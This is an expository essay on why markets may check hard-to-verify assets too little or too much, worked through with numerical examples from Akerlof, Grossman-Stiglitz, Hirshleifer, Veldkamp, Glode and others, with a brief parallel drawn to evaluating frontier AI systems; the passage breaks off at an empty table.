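# Endogenous information acquisition in markets for hard-to-verify assets

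## What it means to pay to check an asset

Information acquisition means spending money, time or effort to get a signal about an asset's quality before making a decision. A surveyor's report on a house is such a signal, and so is what an investor learns from an afternoon spent reading the loan files behind a bond. In the simplest market models, some people just know more than others. When a model also determines who chooses to learn more, as it determines prices, economists call the information acquisition endogenous.

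The question matters most for hard-to-verify assets, whose quality a buyer cannot learn without costly examination, and perhaps not fully even then. Whether anyone pays for the examination depends on the price, what other people already know, and how easily the owner can resell the asset. Economists disagree about whether markets without intervention produce too little checking or too much. The same disagreement now applies to the most capable AI systems, which buyers and governments also struggle to evaluate from outside.

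### Quality that shows late, or never

Goods differ in when buyers can learn their quality. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give petrol as an example of an ordinary good, whose characteristics everyone knows, and clothes as an example of a search good, which the buyer has to inspect before paying. Wine is an experience good, whose quality the buyer learns by drinking it. Phillip Nelson drew up this classification in 1970, and in 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality the buyer may not learn even afterwards. Car repair is the usual example. The customer can see that the car runs again, but not whether it needed a new part or, sometimes, whether the mechanic fitted one.

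Customers seem right to worry. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a doctor's family member. (Doctors' families may differ from others in other ways, including their health, so the gap is only suggestive.) How far competition prevents fraud depends on the assumptions made about customers. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, find that no equilibrium is free of fraud when customers differ in their patience and search costs and this information is private. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, experts behave honestly, but only if customers are alike, using separate experts for diagnosis and repair would be wasteful, and customers can either verify the work or hold the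 expert liable for an inadequate cheap repair.

Most financial assets fall somewhere between wine, whose quality buyers learn by drinking it, and car repair, whose quality they may never learn. The holder of a mortgage-backed bond learns something by seeing whether it pays. But a risky bond can, by luck, pay in full for ten years, just as a safe one would, so the holder may never find out which she had.

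### When only the seller knows

The best-known model of hidden quality, in Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), does not include checking. It uses the example of second-hand cars, whose owners have had time to discover whether they own a bad one (a "lemon"), while buyers have not.

Some round numbers, not Akerlof's own, illustrate the problem. Buyers value a good item at 100 and a bad one at 30, while owners value them at 80 and 20. Every item is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so all of them would be sold if buyers could see their quality. Half the items are good. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average value, 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 30 = 65. Owners of good items want at least 80, so they withdraw them. Buyers infer that the remaining items are bad, and the price falls to between 20 and 30. Even though nobody has lied, a possible gain of 20 is lost on each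 good item that stays with its owner.

How bad this gets depends on the share *q* of items that are good. The average item is worth 30 + 70*q* to a buyer, which reaches 80 when *q* is 5/7, or about 71 percent. Above that share there is a pooling price, at which owners of both good and bad items are willing to sell. Just below that share, all the good items leave the market at once.

In Akerlof's own, harsher example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, an owner values a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times that. At any price *p* up to 2, owners offer only the cars with quality below *p*. The average quality of those cars is *p*/2, so they are worth an average of three quarters of *p* to a buyer. Nobody buys at any price, even though buyers value every car more than its owner does.

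Adverse selection is the worsening of what sellers offer when they know the quality and buyers do not. The term comes from insurance, where the customer knows more than the insurer and a higher premium drives away the healthy first. Akerlof cites a 1956 national survey in which hospital insurance covered 63 percent of people aged 45 to 54 and 31 percent of those over 65. He claims only that such statistics do not contradict his argument. That seems about right, because retirement could also explain some of the gap. Group insurance through employers was the most common form of medical cover, and many people over 65 had left their jobs.

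In the round-number market, someone who can recognise a good item can profit by buying it at 80 and selling it at 100, provided buyers trust the guarantee. Akerlof thought recognising quality was a merchant's main skill, and he listed guarantees, brand names and licences among the institutions that serve a similar purpose.

Sellers can also pay a third party to vouch for them. Long (2023), in *The Market for Lemons and the Regulator's Signalling Problem*, adds an inspectorate that sells certificates to car owners, whose cars are spread evenly in quality from 0 to 1. When certificates are free, owners of the best cars take them, which lowers the average quality of the cars without one. Owners of the next-best cars then have a reason to follow, and this continues until only the worst car is uncertified. When the inspectorate sets the fee that earns it the most, a quarter of the value of a perfect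 car, only the better half of the cars get certified. If it instead issues a random grade much of the time, owners of poor cars start paying for the chance of a good one, and its profit can rise almost fourfold. The extreme version of this result depends on buyers treating any car without a certificate as worthless, which is a strong assumption. Still, a checker whom sellers pay may earn more by being less accurate.

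### What a test is worth to one buyer

Suppose now that the buyer can pay for a test herself. Assume for the moment that the owner knows as little as she does, so there is no adverse selection. The asset will turn out to be worth either 100 or 0, its price is 70, and a share *q* of such assets are worth 100.

Without a test, the buyer makes 100*q* − 70 on average if she buys and 0 if she walks away, so she chooses whichever is larger. With a perfect test, she buys only good assets and makes 30 on each, or 30*q* on average. The test is worth 30*q* minus what she would make on average without it.

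When half the assets are good, buying blind loses 20 on average, so without a test the buyer stays away and earns nothing. With the test she earns 0.5 × 30 = 15 on average, so the test is worth 15. At 70 percent, buying blind breaks even on average and buying with the test earns 0.7 × 30 = 21, so the test is worth 21. At 80 percent, the test raises her average profit from 10 to 24 and is worth 14. At 99 percent, it raises her average profit from 29 to 29.7, so she should pay at most 0.7 for it.

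The value of the test rises until the share of good assets, *q*, reaches 70 percent, and then falls. Below 70 percent, the buyer would walk away without the test, so its value comes from letting her buy good assets she would have missed. That is worth 30*q*, which grows as good assets become more common. Above 70 percent, she would buy anyway, and the test only saves her from wasting 70 on a bad asset. That is worth 70(1 − *q*), which shrinks as bad assets become rarer. The two values are equal at 70 percent, where she is undecided about buying without the test. If the test costs 10, she will pay for it when the share of good assets is between a third and about 86 percent. Outside that range, she doesn't check the asset because she is already fairly sure whether it is good or bad.

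Real tests make mistakes, and the same sums work for a test that gives the right answer four times out of five, whether the asset is good or bad:

| Share of good assets | Best result without a test | Value of a perfect test | Value of a test that is right 80 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 15 | 5 |
| 70% | 0 | 21 | 12.6 |
| 80% | 10 | 14 | 6.4 |
| 99% | 29 | 0.7 | 0 |

The zero in the last row is exact. When 99 percent of assets are good, an asset that fails the weaker test still has about a 96 percent chance of being good, far above the 70 percent at which buying breaks even. She would buy the asset whether it passes or fails, so the test is of no use to her.

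De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, state this in general form. If *v*(*p*) is the most that a person with beliefs *p* can expect to get from any available action, then the value of a signal is the average of *v* over the beliefs she might hold after seeing it, minus *v* at her initial beliefs. This value is never negative, and it is zero exactly when some action that was best beforehand stays best whatever the signal is. According to *The Value of Information and Intensity of Preference*, information is worth most to a person who is indifferent between her options, and less the more strongly she leans towards one of them. This holds under quite general conditions, whatever her wealth and attitude to risk, as long as one measures the value in utility rather than money.

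A yes-or-no purchase is a special case. A lender who can choose how much to lend adjusts the amount a little with every piece of news. For smooth choices like this, De Lara and Gossner find that a signal's value grows roughly with the square of how far it moves her beliefs, so weak signals are worth very little but rarely nothing. All these calculations also assume that the buyer keeps the asset, and a chance to resell it changes what a test is worth to her.

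### Whose gain it is

The 15 and the 21 are private values of information, meaning what a signal is worth to the person who pays for it. The social value of information is what a signal adds to total welfare, after netting out transfers between traders. The private value can be higher or lower than the social value, and the same example shows both cases once the asset is also worth something to its owner. Suppose a good asset is worth 60 to the owner, a bad one is worth nothing, and the price is still 70.

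When 80 percent of the assets are good, the buyer would buy even without the test. The test lets her turn down the bad fifth, which saves her 0.2 × 70 = 14 on average and costs the owner the same 14. She buys the good assets with or without the test, so it has no social value and whatever it costs to run is wasted, even though she would pay up to 14 for it.

At 50 percent there would have been no sale. The test lets good assets move to somebody who values them at 40 more, a total gain of 0.5 × 40 = 20, of which the buyer gets 15 and the owner 5. Here the social value is larger than the private one, and a test costing 17 would be worth running although she would refuse to pay for it. (The fixed price matters a good deal in this second case. An owner willing to come down to 45 would have made the sale with no test at all.)

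Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity*, models a pure version of the first case. Everyone owns the same amount of corn and the same claims to next year's corn, which will be plentiful in one state of the world and scarce in the other. One person who secretly learns which state is coming can trade at the old prices, which raises her expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21. If everyone learns it at once, prices adjust immediately, everyone ends up holding the corn they started with, and expected utility stays at 9.54. Any one person would therefore pay to learn the news privately, but the community gains nothing from it and should not pay for it. This result holds only in a world without production, because public news has social value once people can change what they invest in.

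The argument also needs the term liquidity, which usually means how quickly an owner can sell an asset at a price near its value. Kurlat (2015), in *Liquidity as Social Expertise*, instead measures it as the fraction of the possible gains from trade that the market achieves. In the lemons market with round numbers, trading everything would gain 20 on each good item and 10 on each bad one, or 15 on average. Only the bad half trades, which gains 5 on average across all items, so liquidity on his measure is one third. The two definitions usually agree, since an asset that would sell for 80 only if its owner waited for an expert buyer is illiquid in either sense.

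The AI case has four parties. A developer builds a frontier AI system, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time and the software around it. A buyer, which may be a company, a public body or one person, pays to use it. A government may also be a buyer, but it has to decide what to allow too, and the harm it worries about can fall on people who had no part in any sale. An outside evaluator is a person or body other than the developer that runs evaluations, which are tests of what a system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. The developer normally knows the most, though it can be unsure about its own system in a way that the owner of an old car seldom is.

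Whether markets seem to check too little or too much depends on which of these cases one takes as typical. Economists who expect too little checking have something like the 50 percent case in mind, where whoever pays for the test collects only part of its value and others free-ride, benefiting from the check without paying for it. Hirshleifer described this as the traditional position on research and invention. He contrasted it with the force at work in the 80 percent case, where the informed trader's gain is another trader's loss and people will spend real resources to be the one who gains. There is no single answer in a third group of models, where the value of a test to each buyer depends on what she expects the other buyers to do. Two markets with the same assets and the same cost of testing can therefore settle at quite different amounts of checking.

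## The view that too little is learned because others share the benefit

Economists who expect markets to check too little reason that once one person has paid to discover information, any number of people can use it. Suppose 200 companies buy the same software, and there is a 2 percent chance that it contains a flaw that would cost each of them 5 million dollars. A test costs 1 million dollars and would find the flaw early enough to repair it for free. On average, the test saves each company 0.02 × 5 million = 100,000 dollars, so no company would pay for it alone, even though it saves all 200 together 20 million dollars, twenty times its cost.

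This example assumes that every company faces the same flaw. If flaws came from the way each company installed the software, the others would learn little from a test at one of them, and 1 million would be too much to pay for it. The 5 million must also be real damage and not an overpayment that the seller keeps, or most of the 20 million would only be a transfer. By contrast, harm to people who are not buyers adds to the total without raising what any buyer would pay. The result also depends on the companies being similar in size. A company that stood to lose more than 50 million would pay for the test on its own, and the other 199 would benefit for free.

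### Waiting for somebody else to pay

Free-riding can prevent a test that each buyer would pay for if she were alone. In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) described a game in which one volunteer is enough to provide something for everybody. Suppose the test costs *c* and is worth *v* > *c* to each of *N* buyers. Everybody learns the result if anybody tests, and each buyer decides without knowing what the others will do. Diekmann (1993) points out that the game has *N* equilibria in which exactly one buyer pays. Buyers usually cannot reach any of these without coordinating, since each would prefer that someone else pay.

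There is one more equilibrium, in which all the buyers behave alike and each skips the test with probability *q*. A buyer who tests gets *v* − *c* for certain. A buyer who skips gets *v* unless all the others skip too, which is worth *v*(1 − *q*ᴺ⁻¹) on average. She will leave the decision to chance only if the two are equal:

*v* − *c* = *v*(1 − *q*ᴺ⁻¹), and therefore *q*ᴺ⁻¹ = *c*/*v*.

So *q* is *c*/*v* to the power 1/(*N* − 1). Nobody tests when all *N* buyers skip, which has probability *q*ᴺ, or *c*/*v* to the power *N*/(*N* − 1). If the test costs half of what it is worth to each buyer, the results are:

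| Number of buyers | Chance that a given buyer tests | Chance that nobody tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 10 | 7% | 46% |
| 200 | 0.3% | 49.8% |

As the group grows, the chance that nobody tests approaches *c*/*v*. *Modeling Helping Behavior in Emergency Evacuations Using Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (2020) gives the same limit for passers-by who might rescue an injured person, where the chance of a rescue approaches one minus the ratio of cost to benefit. A cheap test is therefore likely to be done even in a large group. If it costs a tenth of what it is worth to each buyer, it goes undone at most 10 percent of the time.

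The loss can still be large. Suppose the test costs 1 million and is worth 2 million to each of 200 buyers. Since each buyer is indifferent between testing and skipping, each gets 1 million on average, the same as if she were the only buyer. Together they get 200 million, compared with 399 million if just one buyer had paid for the test.

Laboratory evidence supports only part of this. *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that people volunteer less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts. But *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (Ginzburg, 2025) reports that experiments typically fail to confirm that larger groups also end up without a volunteer more often. The 46 and 49.8 percent in the table are therefore probably too pessimistic for real groups.

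A volunteer in these games always succeeds, but someone who examines a hard-to-verify asset may find nothing. Ginzburg allows for failure in a model of voters who search for a fact and share whatever they find. A voter with more contacts has more people to learn from, but each of them searches less. Whether she is more likely to end up knowing the fact depends on the chance that a little more effort will succeed after earlier effort has failed, divided by the cost of that extra effort. This ratio is *h*. In equilibrium, *h* × (1 − *π*) × *v* = 1, where *π* is the chance that the voter ends up knowing the fact and *v* is what knowing it is worth to her.

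Having more contacts leaves voters better informed about facts that turn up early or not at all, such as how a politician voted, because *h* is higher when people search less, so *π* has to rise. It leaves them less informed about facts that tend to emerge only after long work, such as whether the politician is corrupt, because for these facts *h* falls when people search less. Free-riding would then do the most harm where facts are hardest to check. The model assumes that voters lose nothing by sharing, which is less plausible for buyers who compete with one another.

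### What traders learn from the price

An investor who has paid for research may reveal what she learned through her trades, even if she tells no one. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) models this effect. Traders can hold a safe asset or a risky one whose return is *θ* + *ε*. Anyone can pay *c* to observe *θ*, but nobody can observe *ε* in advance. Traders are identical until some of them decide to pay.

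Traders who know that *θ* is high buy more, which pushes up the price. The others see only the price, but they know from experience how prices and returns go together, so they treat a high price as a sign of good news. The amount of the asset on sale also varies at random, and they cannot see it, so a high price may mean only that little was on sale. Economists call this random variation noise.

Under the model's assumptions about risk and probability, seeing the price is as informative as seeing *θ* with some error. The error is larger when supply varies more, and smaller when more traders are informed, because their buying has more effect on the price. So as more people pay for the research, those who have not paid learn more from the price and have less reason to do so.

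The share who pay settles where informed and uninformed traders are equally well off. That happens when

e²ᵃᶜ = (variance of the return given only the price) ÷ (variance of the return given *θ*),

where *a* measures how much traders dislike risk, and variance measures how uncertain they still are about the return.

As an example with invented numbers, let *θ* and *ε* each have a variance of 1. An informed trader then faces a variance of 1, and a trader with no information at all faces 2. If the research costs 91 dollars and *a* is 0.001 per dollar, the left-hand side is 1.2. Suppose also that supply varies just enough for the price to reveal half the variance of *θ* when 10 percent of traders are informed. The uninformed then face a variance of 1.5, which is above 1.2, so more of them pay for the research. If 40 percent were informed, the uninformed would face about 1.06, and some informed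 traders would stop paying. The market settles at 20 percent, where the uninformed face 1.2. The price then reveals 80 percent of the variance of *θ* to the four fifths of traders who have paid nothing.

More noise does not change that 80 percent. If the random swings in supply double in size, the price is harder to read, research becomes more profitable, and the informed share rises to 40 percent. Grossman and Stiglitz prove that the two effects cancel out whenever some traders pay and some do not. Cheaper research does make the price more revealing. If research costs about 24 dollars, 44 percent of traders pay for it and the price reveals 95 percent of the variance of *θ*.

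Without any noise, the model has no equilibrium. If even a few traders were informed, everybody could work out *θ* from the price. Each informed trader, believing her own trades too small to affect the price, would then stop paying for research. But if nobody paid, the price would reveal nothing about *θ*, and research would be well worth 91 dollars again. Grossman and Stiglitz conclude that prices cannot fully reflect information that is costly to collect, because whoever collected it would earn nothing from it.

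This paradox depends on traders ignoring their own effect on the price. In *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents*, Pastushkov (2024) recalls that Albert Kyle found this implausible in 1989 and studied traders who account for their effect, which makes prices less informative. Pastushkov simulated 100 traders who learn by trial and error how much to invest and whether to buy a signal. Prices were less informative than in a purely competitive market when information was cheap, as in Kyle's model, but could be more informative when it was expensive.

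### Less than full information, and less than enough

None of this shows that traders learn too little. Grossman and Stiglitz say that they have not considered whether more information would benefit society. Answering that question requires a model of who gains from an accurate price.

Nikandrova (2014), in *Informational and Allocative Efficiency in Financial Markets with Costly Information*, models trade in an asset that will turn out to be worth either 0 or 1. Traders arrive one at a time and deal with a market maker, who posts a buying price and a selling price. Some traders can pay for a signal about the asset. Others trade for reasons of their own, and each values the asset differently.

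Because the signal has a fixed cost, people stop buying it once the price is close to 0 or 1. For example, a signal that is right 80 percent of the time and costs 0.1 (illustrative figures) is worth at most 1.2 × *p*(1 − *p*) when the price is *p*, so nobody buys it once the price is above about 0.91 or below about 0.09. Trades then reveal no new information and the price stays where it is, even though an asset whose price has stopped at 0.91 still turns out worthless about one time in eleven.

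A more accurate price would benefit people who trade for their own reasons, because they value the asset differently from the market maker and an accurate price would help the asset reach whoever values it most. Traders deciding whether to buy a signal ignore this benefit. But when some traders are informed, the market maker also protects itself by widening the gap between its buying and selling prices, which keeps some of the others from trading today. In Nikandrova's simulations, the market produces less information than a patient planner would want and more than an impatient one would.

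Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024), in *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*, find that cheaper information can reduce a shortfall in learning all at once rather than gradually. In their model, traders take turns predicting what a security will pay, and each earns more the more she improves on the last prediction. A prediction can get stuck if every trader agrees with it, even when together they know enough to correct it.

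Suppose two traders each see a different coin, and a security pays 1 if the coins match and 0 otherwise. If the coins are fair, each trader expects 0.5 whatever she sees, so the prediction stays at 0.5. If traders are scored by squared error, looking at the other coin is worth 0.25. If the coins are known to match 98 percent of the time, the prediction can stay at 0.98, and looking is worth only about 0.02. If looking costs 0.05, someone will check the other coin only in the first case.

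For any cost above zero, there are starting beliefs so confident that nobody checks a security like this one. Galanis and Mikhalishchev show that this problem does not arise for securities that pay a different amount in every state of the world. Once information is cheap enough, the prediction always reaches the true value, and a small fall in cost can be enough to get it there. A poll of the same traders would improve only gradually as the cost fell. The market may do well partly because its rules pay traders directly for improving the prediction, which ordinary markets do not do. Galanis and Mikhalishchev also cite several experiments in which traders bought too much information, which is hard to explain by free-riding.

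### Information for sale

In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, every trader who wants the research pays the same fixed amount, however many others buy it. Veldkamp (2006), in *Media Frenzies in Markets for Financial Information*, adds suppliers who do the research once, at a high fixed cost, and sell copies that cost nothing to make. Buyers may not resell the copies, and anyone can become a supplier. Competition lowers the price of a copy to the cost of the research divided by the number of buyers, so information gets cheaper as more people want it.

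The numbers from the previous example can be extended to show this. Suppose there are 10,000 investors and the research costs 150,000 dollars:

| Share of investors who buy | Price that covers the research | What a copy is worth to an investor |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1,500 | $344 |
| 5% | $300 | $294 |
| 10% | $150 | $203 |
| 20% | $75 | $91 |
| 30% | $50 | $48 |

A copy of the information is worth less as more investors buy it, because the asset's price then reveals more to those who have not. But at first the cost per buyer falls even faster. Few investors would buy at 1,500 dollars, so there would be no market if suppliers had to start with only a few buyers. In Veldkamp's model, however, a supplier knows that more than a tenth of investors would pay 100 dollars, and so enters the market. About 28 percent of investors end up buying, at about 54 dollars each, even though no investor would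 have spent 150,000 dollars alone.

If the research cost more than about 206,000 dollars, no price would cover it. About 12 percent of investors would be informed at a cost just below that, and none at a cost just above it. When the asset's payoff becomes more volatile, information about it is worth more, and the market can also jump from no research to a good deal of it.

Cheap copies also lead investors to buy the same signal. If the cost of research did not depend on what other investors bought, each would prefer information that the price did not already reflect. In Veldkamp's model, information that few people want is expensive, so investors who can follow only a few assets choose the ones that others follow. They may research one of two identical assets heavily and the other not at all, and pay more for the first because they see it as less risky. Selling information therefore reduces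 free-riding on popular assets but does little for obscure ones. A mistake in a popular report can also mislead most of the informed investors at once.

Veldkamp looked for this pattern in 23 emerging stock markets from 1989 to 2002, using stories in the *Financial Times* as a measure of cheap information. A 50 percent change in the value of a country's shares was associated with about 15 extra stories that week. More news also coincided with higher prices and bigger price differences between countries. This fits the model, although newspapers also cover countries in turmoil for readers who own no shares there.

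Buyers of the same report may know different things if they read it at different times. Shrestha, Subedi and Shrestha (2026), in *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information*, model people who pay to update what they know about something that keeps changing. If everyone's information is old, their forecasts all drift back towards the long-run average, so they agree closely even though each is very uncertain. Agreement among investors is therefore weak evidence that any of them has updated their information recently.

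### Subscriptions, secrets and shared bills

Those who doubt that free-riding is a serious problem point out that people get around it by selling research by subscription, keeping it to themselves, or paying for it jointly. Commercial evaluators of AI systems can try the same methods.

In the software example, a tester who charged each subscriber 50,000 dollars would need only 20 of the 200 companies to subscribe. Subscriptions work when the seller can prevent copying and outsiders cannot guess the answer by watching the subscribers. A software test may meet neither condition, because its result can fit in one sentence and the other companies will notice when subscribers stop using the product. Investment research is easier to sell by subscription because it goes out of date, so a reader with last month's copy still has a reason to pay for the next one. Subscribers also need to trust the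 tester, since few of them could tell a careful report from a careless one.

Secrecy helps an investor who can trade in large amounts before the price adjusts, but not a company that only wants to use the software, which saves 100,000 dollars on average whether or not the other companies know about the flaw. Even when secrecy makes a test worth paying for, the other 199 companies remain uninformed, so most of the 20 million dollars is still lost.

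If the companies paid jointly, each would spend 5,000 dollars for a benefit of 100,000, but a company that expects the others to pay can save its 5,000. Weesie and Franzen studied a volunteer's dilemma in which the volunteers split the cost equally. Their theory predicts that more people volunteer than when each pays in full, but that larger groups still provide too little. Bergstrom (2012), in *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma*, finds that the chance of nobody acting also rises with group size when only one of the volunteers has to do the job. The two arrangements are equivalent for buyers who care only about their average cost. When the test costs half of what it is worth to each buyer, either arrangement lowers the chance that nobody tests from 25 to 11 percent for two buyers, from 46 to 25 percent for ten, and from nearly 50 to about 28 percent for a very large group.

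A binding agreement can do better. If the test goes ahead only when all 200 companies sign, a company that refuses gives up 95,000 dollars, so each has a reason to sign. But one stubborn or careless company can then block the test. Requiring only 150 signatures removes that risk, but it lets every company hope to be one of the 50 that pay nothing. Joint payment is therefore most likely to work in small groups whose members know one another, or where a trade association or government can make everyone contribute.

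## The view that too much is learned because the gain comes from other traders

The software test was worth running because it led to a repair, but much of what traders pay to learn leads to no such improvement. Suppose an investor finds out today what the newspapers will print tomorrow, and buys shares from people who do not know yet. She gains what they lose, and the company produces what it would have produced anyway. Economists who expect markets to check too much think a good deal of financial research is like this. Other traders cannot free-ride on such research, because it is profitable only while they lack it.

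### News that would have come out anyway

Hirshleifer distinguishes foreknowledge from discovery. Foreknowledge means learning early what everyone will know in time, such as next year's weather. Discovery means finding something that would stay hidden unless somebody looked, such as an alloy that withstands enormous heat. In his corn economy, the person with secret news of next year's harvest reaches an expected utility of 10.21 by trading for her own use. She can raise it to 10.88, without adding any corn, by putting all her wealth into claims on corn in the state she knows is coming and then publishing the news so that their price rises.

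Early news can also do harm. Suppose a farmer on a hill harvests 160 sacks in a wet year and 40 in a dry one, while her neighbour in the valley harvests 40 in a wet year and 160 in a dry one. Wet and dry years are equally likely. If the two agree beforehand to share everything equally, each gets 100 sacks whatever the weather. Suppose also that each farmer's utility is the logarithm of the harvest, the form Hirshleifer uses. Farming alone is then as good as a guaranteed 80 sacks (the square root of 160 × 40), so the agreement is worth 20 sacks to each farmer.

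If the hill farmer can secretly learn the weather before she signs, she refuses in a wet year and keeps her 160 sacks, and signs in a dry year and gets 100. She would trade up to about 26 sacks for this forecast, even though it doesn't increase the two farms' total harvest of 200 sacks and it lowers her neighbour's average from 100 to 70. If he suspects this, he will realise that she signs only in dry years, when he would be giving away 60 sacks. He then refuses too, which returns both of them to the equivalent of 80 sacks, so she would be better off if she could prove that she had not looked at the forecast.

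A forecast on the radio would also prevent the farmers' agreement, since those about to have a good year would not sign. Hirshleifer shows that people who dislike risk would pay to keep such news from coming out before they trade. News that arrives after the farmers have signed does not cause this harm, because the agreement still holds.

A forecast that arrives before planting is different, since the farmers can act on it. Suppose it lets them choose better seed and raises every harvest by a quarter. Without an agreement, each farmer has 200 or 50 sacks, which is as good to them as a certain 100, so the better seed only just makes up for the lost insurance. If they had signed one before hearing the forecast, each would have 125.

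News that could improve production may not do so if its owner keeps it secret. In another of Hirshleifer's examples, each person can give up one unit of corn today to produce 2.5 units next year, but only in the state she chooses, plentiful or scarce. A claim on one unit in the plentiful state sells for 0.3, and a claim on one unit in the scarce state sells for 0.5, so producing for the scarce state earns 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 and producing for the plentiful state earns 0.75. Someone who secretly learns that next year will be plentiful still produces for the scarce state, because other people will pay her 1.25 for claims that she knows are worthless. If everyone hears the news, prices change and everyone produces for the state that will occur. On Hirshleifer's figures, secret news raises its owner's expected utility by about 0.67, some ninety times the 0.0075 or so that each person gains from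 public news.

People may also overpay for public information if they disagree about what it will show. Hirshleifer imagines a horse race that costs 100 dollars to stage, although knowing which horse is fastest is worth only 5 dollars to society. An owner who is sure of winning 90 dollars in bets would not stage the race alone, but several owners might well share the cost if each is sure that his own horse is the fastest.

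### Expertise bought to bargain better

Glode, Green and Lowery (2012), in *Financial Expertise as an Arms Race*, study firms that pay for expertise in order to get better prices from one another. Suppose an asset will turn out to be worth 110 or 90, with equal probability. One firm owns it, and another has a use for it that adds 8 to its value, perhaps because a customer is waiting. Both firms know about the 8. The buyer makes a single offer, which the seller can accept or refuse.

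A seller with no expertise accepts 100, and the buyer keeps the whole gain of 8. Suppose instead that the seller employs analysts who judge whether the asset is worth 110 or 90 and are right 70 percent of the time. The seller then values the asset at 104 after a good report and 96 after a bad one. An offer of 104 always succeeds and leaves the buyer with 4 on average. An offer of 96 succeeds only after a bad report, so the buyer makes 8 half the time, which also averages 4. In the model, an indifferent buyer offers the higher price. The seller therefore gains 4 from employing the analysts, even though it accepts the offer whatever they report.

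If the analysts were right 75 percent of the time, a sure sale would cost the buyer 105 and leave it with only 3. It would offer 95 instead, half the sales would fail, and the seller would gain nothing from its analysts. In general, the buyer makes the higher offer only while

*e* × (*v*ₕ − *v*ₗ) ≤ *Δ*,

where *e* is the amount by which the analysts' accuracy exceeds one half, *v*ₕ and *v*ₗ are the asset's two possible values, and *Δ* is half the gain from trade. Firms therefore want to look well informed, but not so well informed that others stop making them good offers.

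Each firm is equally likely to be the buyer or the seller next time. If neither has analysts, each makes 4 on average. If only one has them, it makes 6 and the other makes 2. If both have them, each makes 4 again, minus what the analysts cost. As long as analysts cost less than 2 per trade, both firms hire them and both end up worse off. Glode and colleagues compare this to a divorce in which each side hires an expensive lawyer because the other has one. They also cite Ashenfelter and Bloom's study of labour arbitration, which found that lawyers made no difference to the outcome when both sides had them, but a side without one did significantly worse.

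So far the only loss is the analysts' pay. But suppose the economy becomes more uncertain, so the asset may be worth 115 or 85. With the same analysts, the buyer must offer 106 to be sure of a sale, which leaves it a gain of 2, while offering 94 gains it 4 on average. The buyer therefore offers 94, half the sales fail, and each failure loses a gain from trade of 8. Firms may hire the analysts even if they expect this to happen occasionally. With illustrative costs and the same accuracy of 70 percent, Glode and colleagues find that the arms race continues as long as the chance of a volatile period is below about 5 percent when volatility rises by a tenth, or about 15 percent when it rises by half.

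This could explain why financial firms lay off experts after a crisis, when one might expect them to need more. It does not show that firms have too much expertise overall, because the model assumes that expertise has no social use. Glode and colleagues say they assume this to isolate one incentive and do not believe it is true of real firms.

Trade also does not always collapse when one side knows more. *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons* (Durvasula and Roughgarden, 2026) identifies broad conditions under which a buyer and a seller achieve a fixed fraction of the possible gains, even in the worst equilibrium. The main obstacle is rare bad news. In one example, a seller receives a warning if the item is among the very worst. If buyers assume that only sellers with a warning will sell, they will offer so little that only those sellers accept. When one seller in ten gets a warning,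 this equilibrium yields less than 1 percent of the possible gains. The same market also has equilibria with far more trade.

### Spoiling what is left for others

Informed buyers can also harm people they never trade with by taking the better assets and leaving a worse mix for others, which economists call cream-skimming. Kellogg Insight's *Why Debt Markets Collapse* illustrates this with boxes of eggs. If some shoppers start looking inside the boxes and buy only those with no bad eggs, the other shoppers get more bad eggs and pay less. Looking inside then becomes more profitable, and shoppers who do not look may eventually stop buying.

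The eggs illustrate a model from *Valuation, Adverse Selection, and Market Collapses* (Fishman and Parker, 2015). A simplified version has 100 projects, each of which needs 70 to start. Eighty are good and will pay 100, while twenty are bad and will pay nothing. Examining a project costs 18. Investors who do not examine projects cannot tell a rejected project from one that nobody has examined. Investors who do examine them buy the good ones at the price others would pay, or at 70 if nobody else is buying.

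| Projects examined | Average value of the projects left | Average gain from examining another |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 16 |
| 25 | 75 | 20 |
| 50 | 66.7 | 24 |

If nobody else examines projects, an investor gains 16 from examining one but spends 18, so nobody starts. Once investors examine more than about 14 projects, each further examination gains more than it costs, so every investor with the staff to examine projects does so. The market can therefore settle with investors examining either no projects or as many as they can manage.

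With no checking, all 100 projects get funded and the total gain is 80 × 30 − 20 × 70 = 1,000. If investors have enough staff to examine 50 projects, they fund the 40 good ones they find, and the gain is 40 × 30 − 50 × 18 = 300. The other 50 projects, 40 of them good, get nothing because an average project in the pool is no longer worth the 70 it needs. Even with enough staff to examine all 100, the gain is only 80 × 30 − 100 × 18 = 600.

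Fishman and Parker also find that the equilibrium without valuation is the most efficient, despite the bad projects it funds. They use the term "valuation run" for a sudden switch to checking, and say that it looks like a credit crunch. In the example, a large investor could prevent a run by promising to pay 80 for any project, which would hold the gain from checking at 16. They find that a large investor can do this only by committing to a price in advance, and that it may need a subsidy.

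### More dealers and higher profits

In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, informed traders reveal part of what they know through the price. *Cream skimming in financial markets* (Bolton, Santos and Scheinkman, 2015) studies a market where dealers keep their information to themselves, because they negotiate in private and nobody else sees the price. Asset owners can sell to a dealer, who can recognise a good asset, or on a public exchange, where buyers cannot. Anyone can become a dealer by paying for training, which costs some people more than others.

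Suppose 60 of 100 businesses for sale are worth 100 each and the other 40 are worth 40 each. The owners do not know which kind they have until a dealer makes an offer. Each dealer buys one good business and splits equally with its owner the difference between its value and the exchange price.

| Dealers | Price on the exchange | Price a dealer pays | Dealer's profit | Average extra an owner gets for a good business |
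|---|---|---|---|---|
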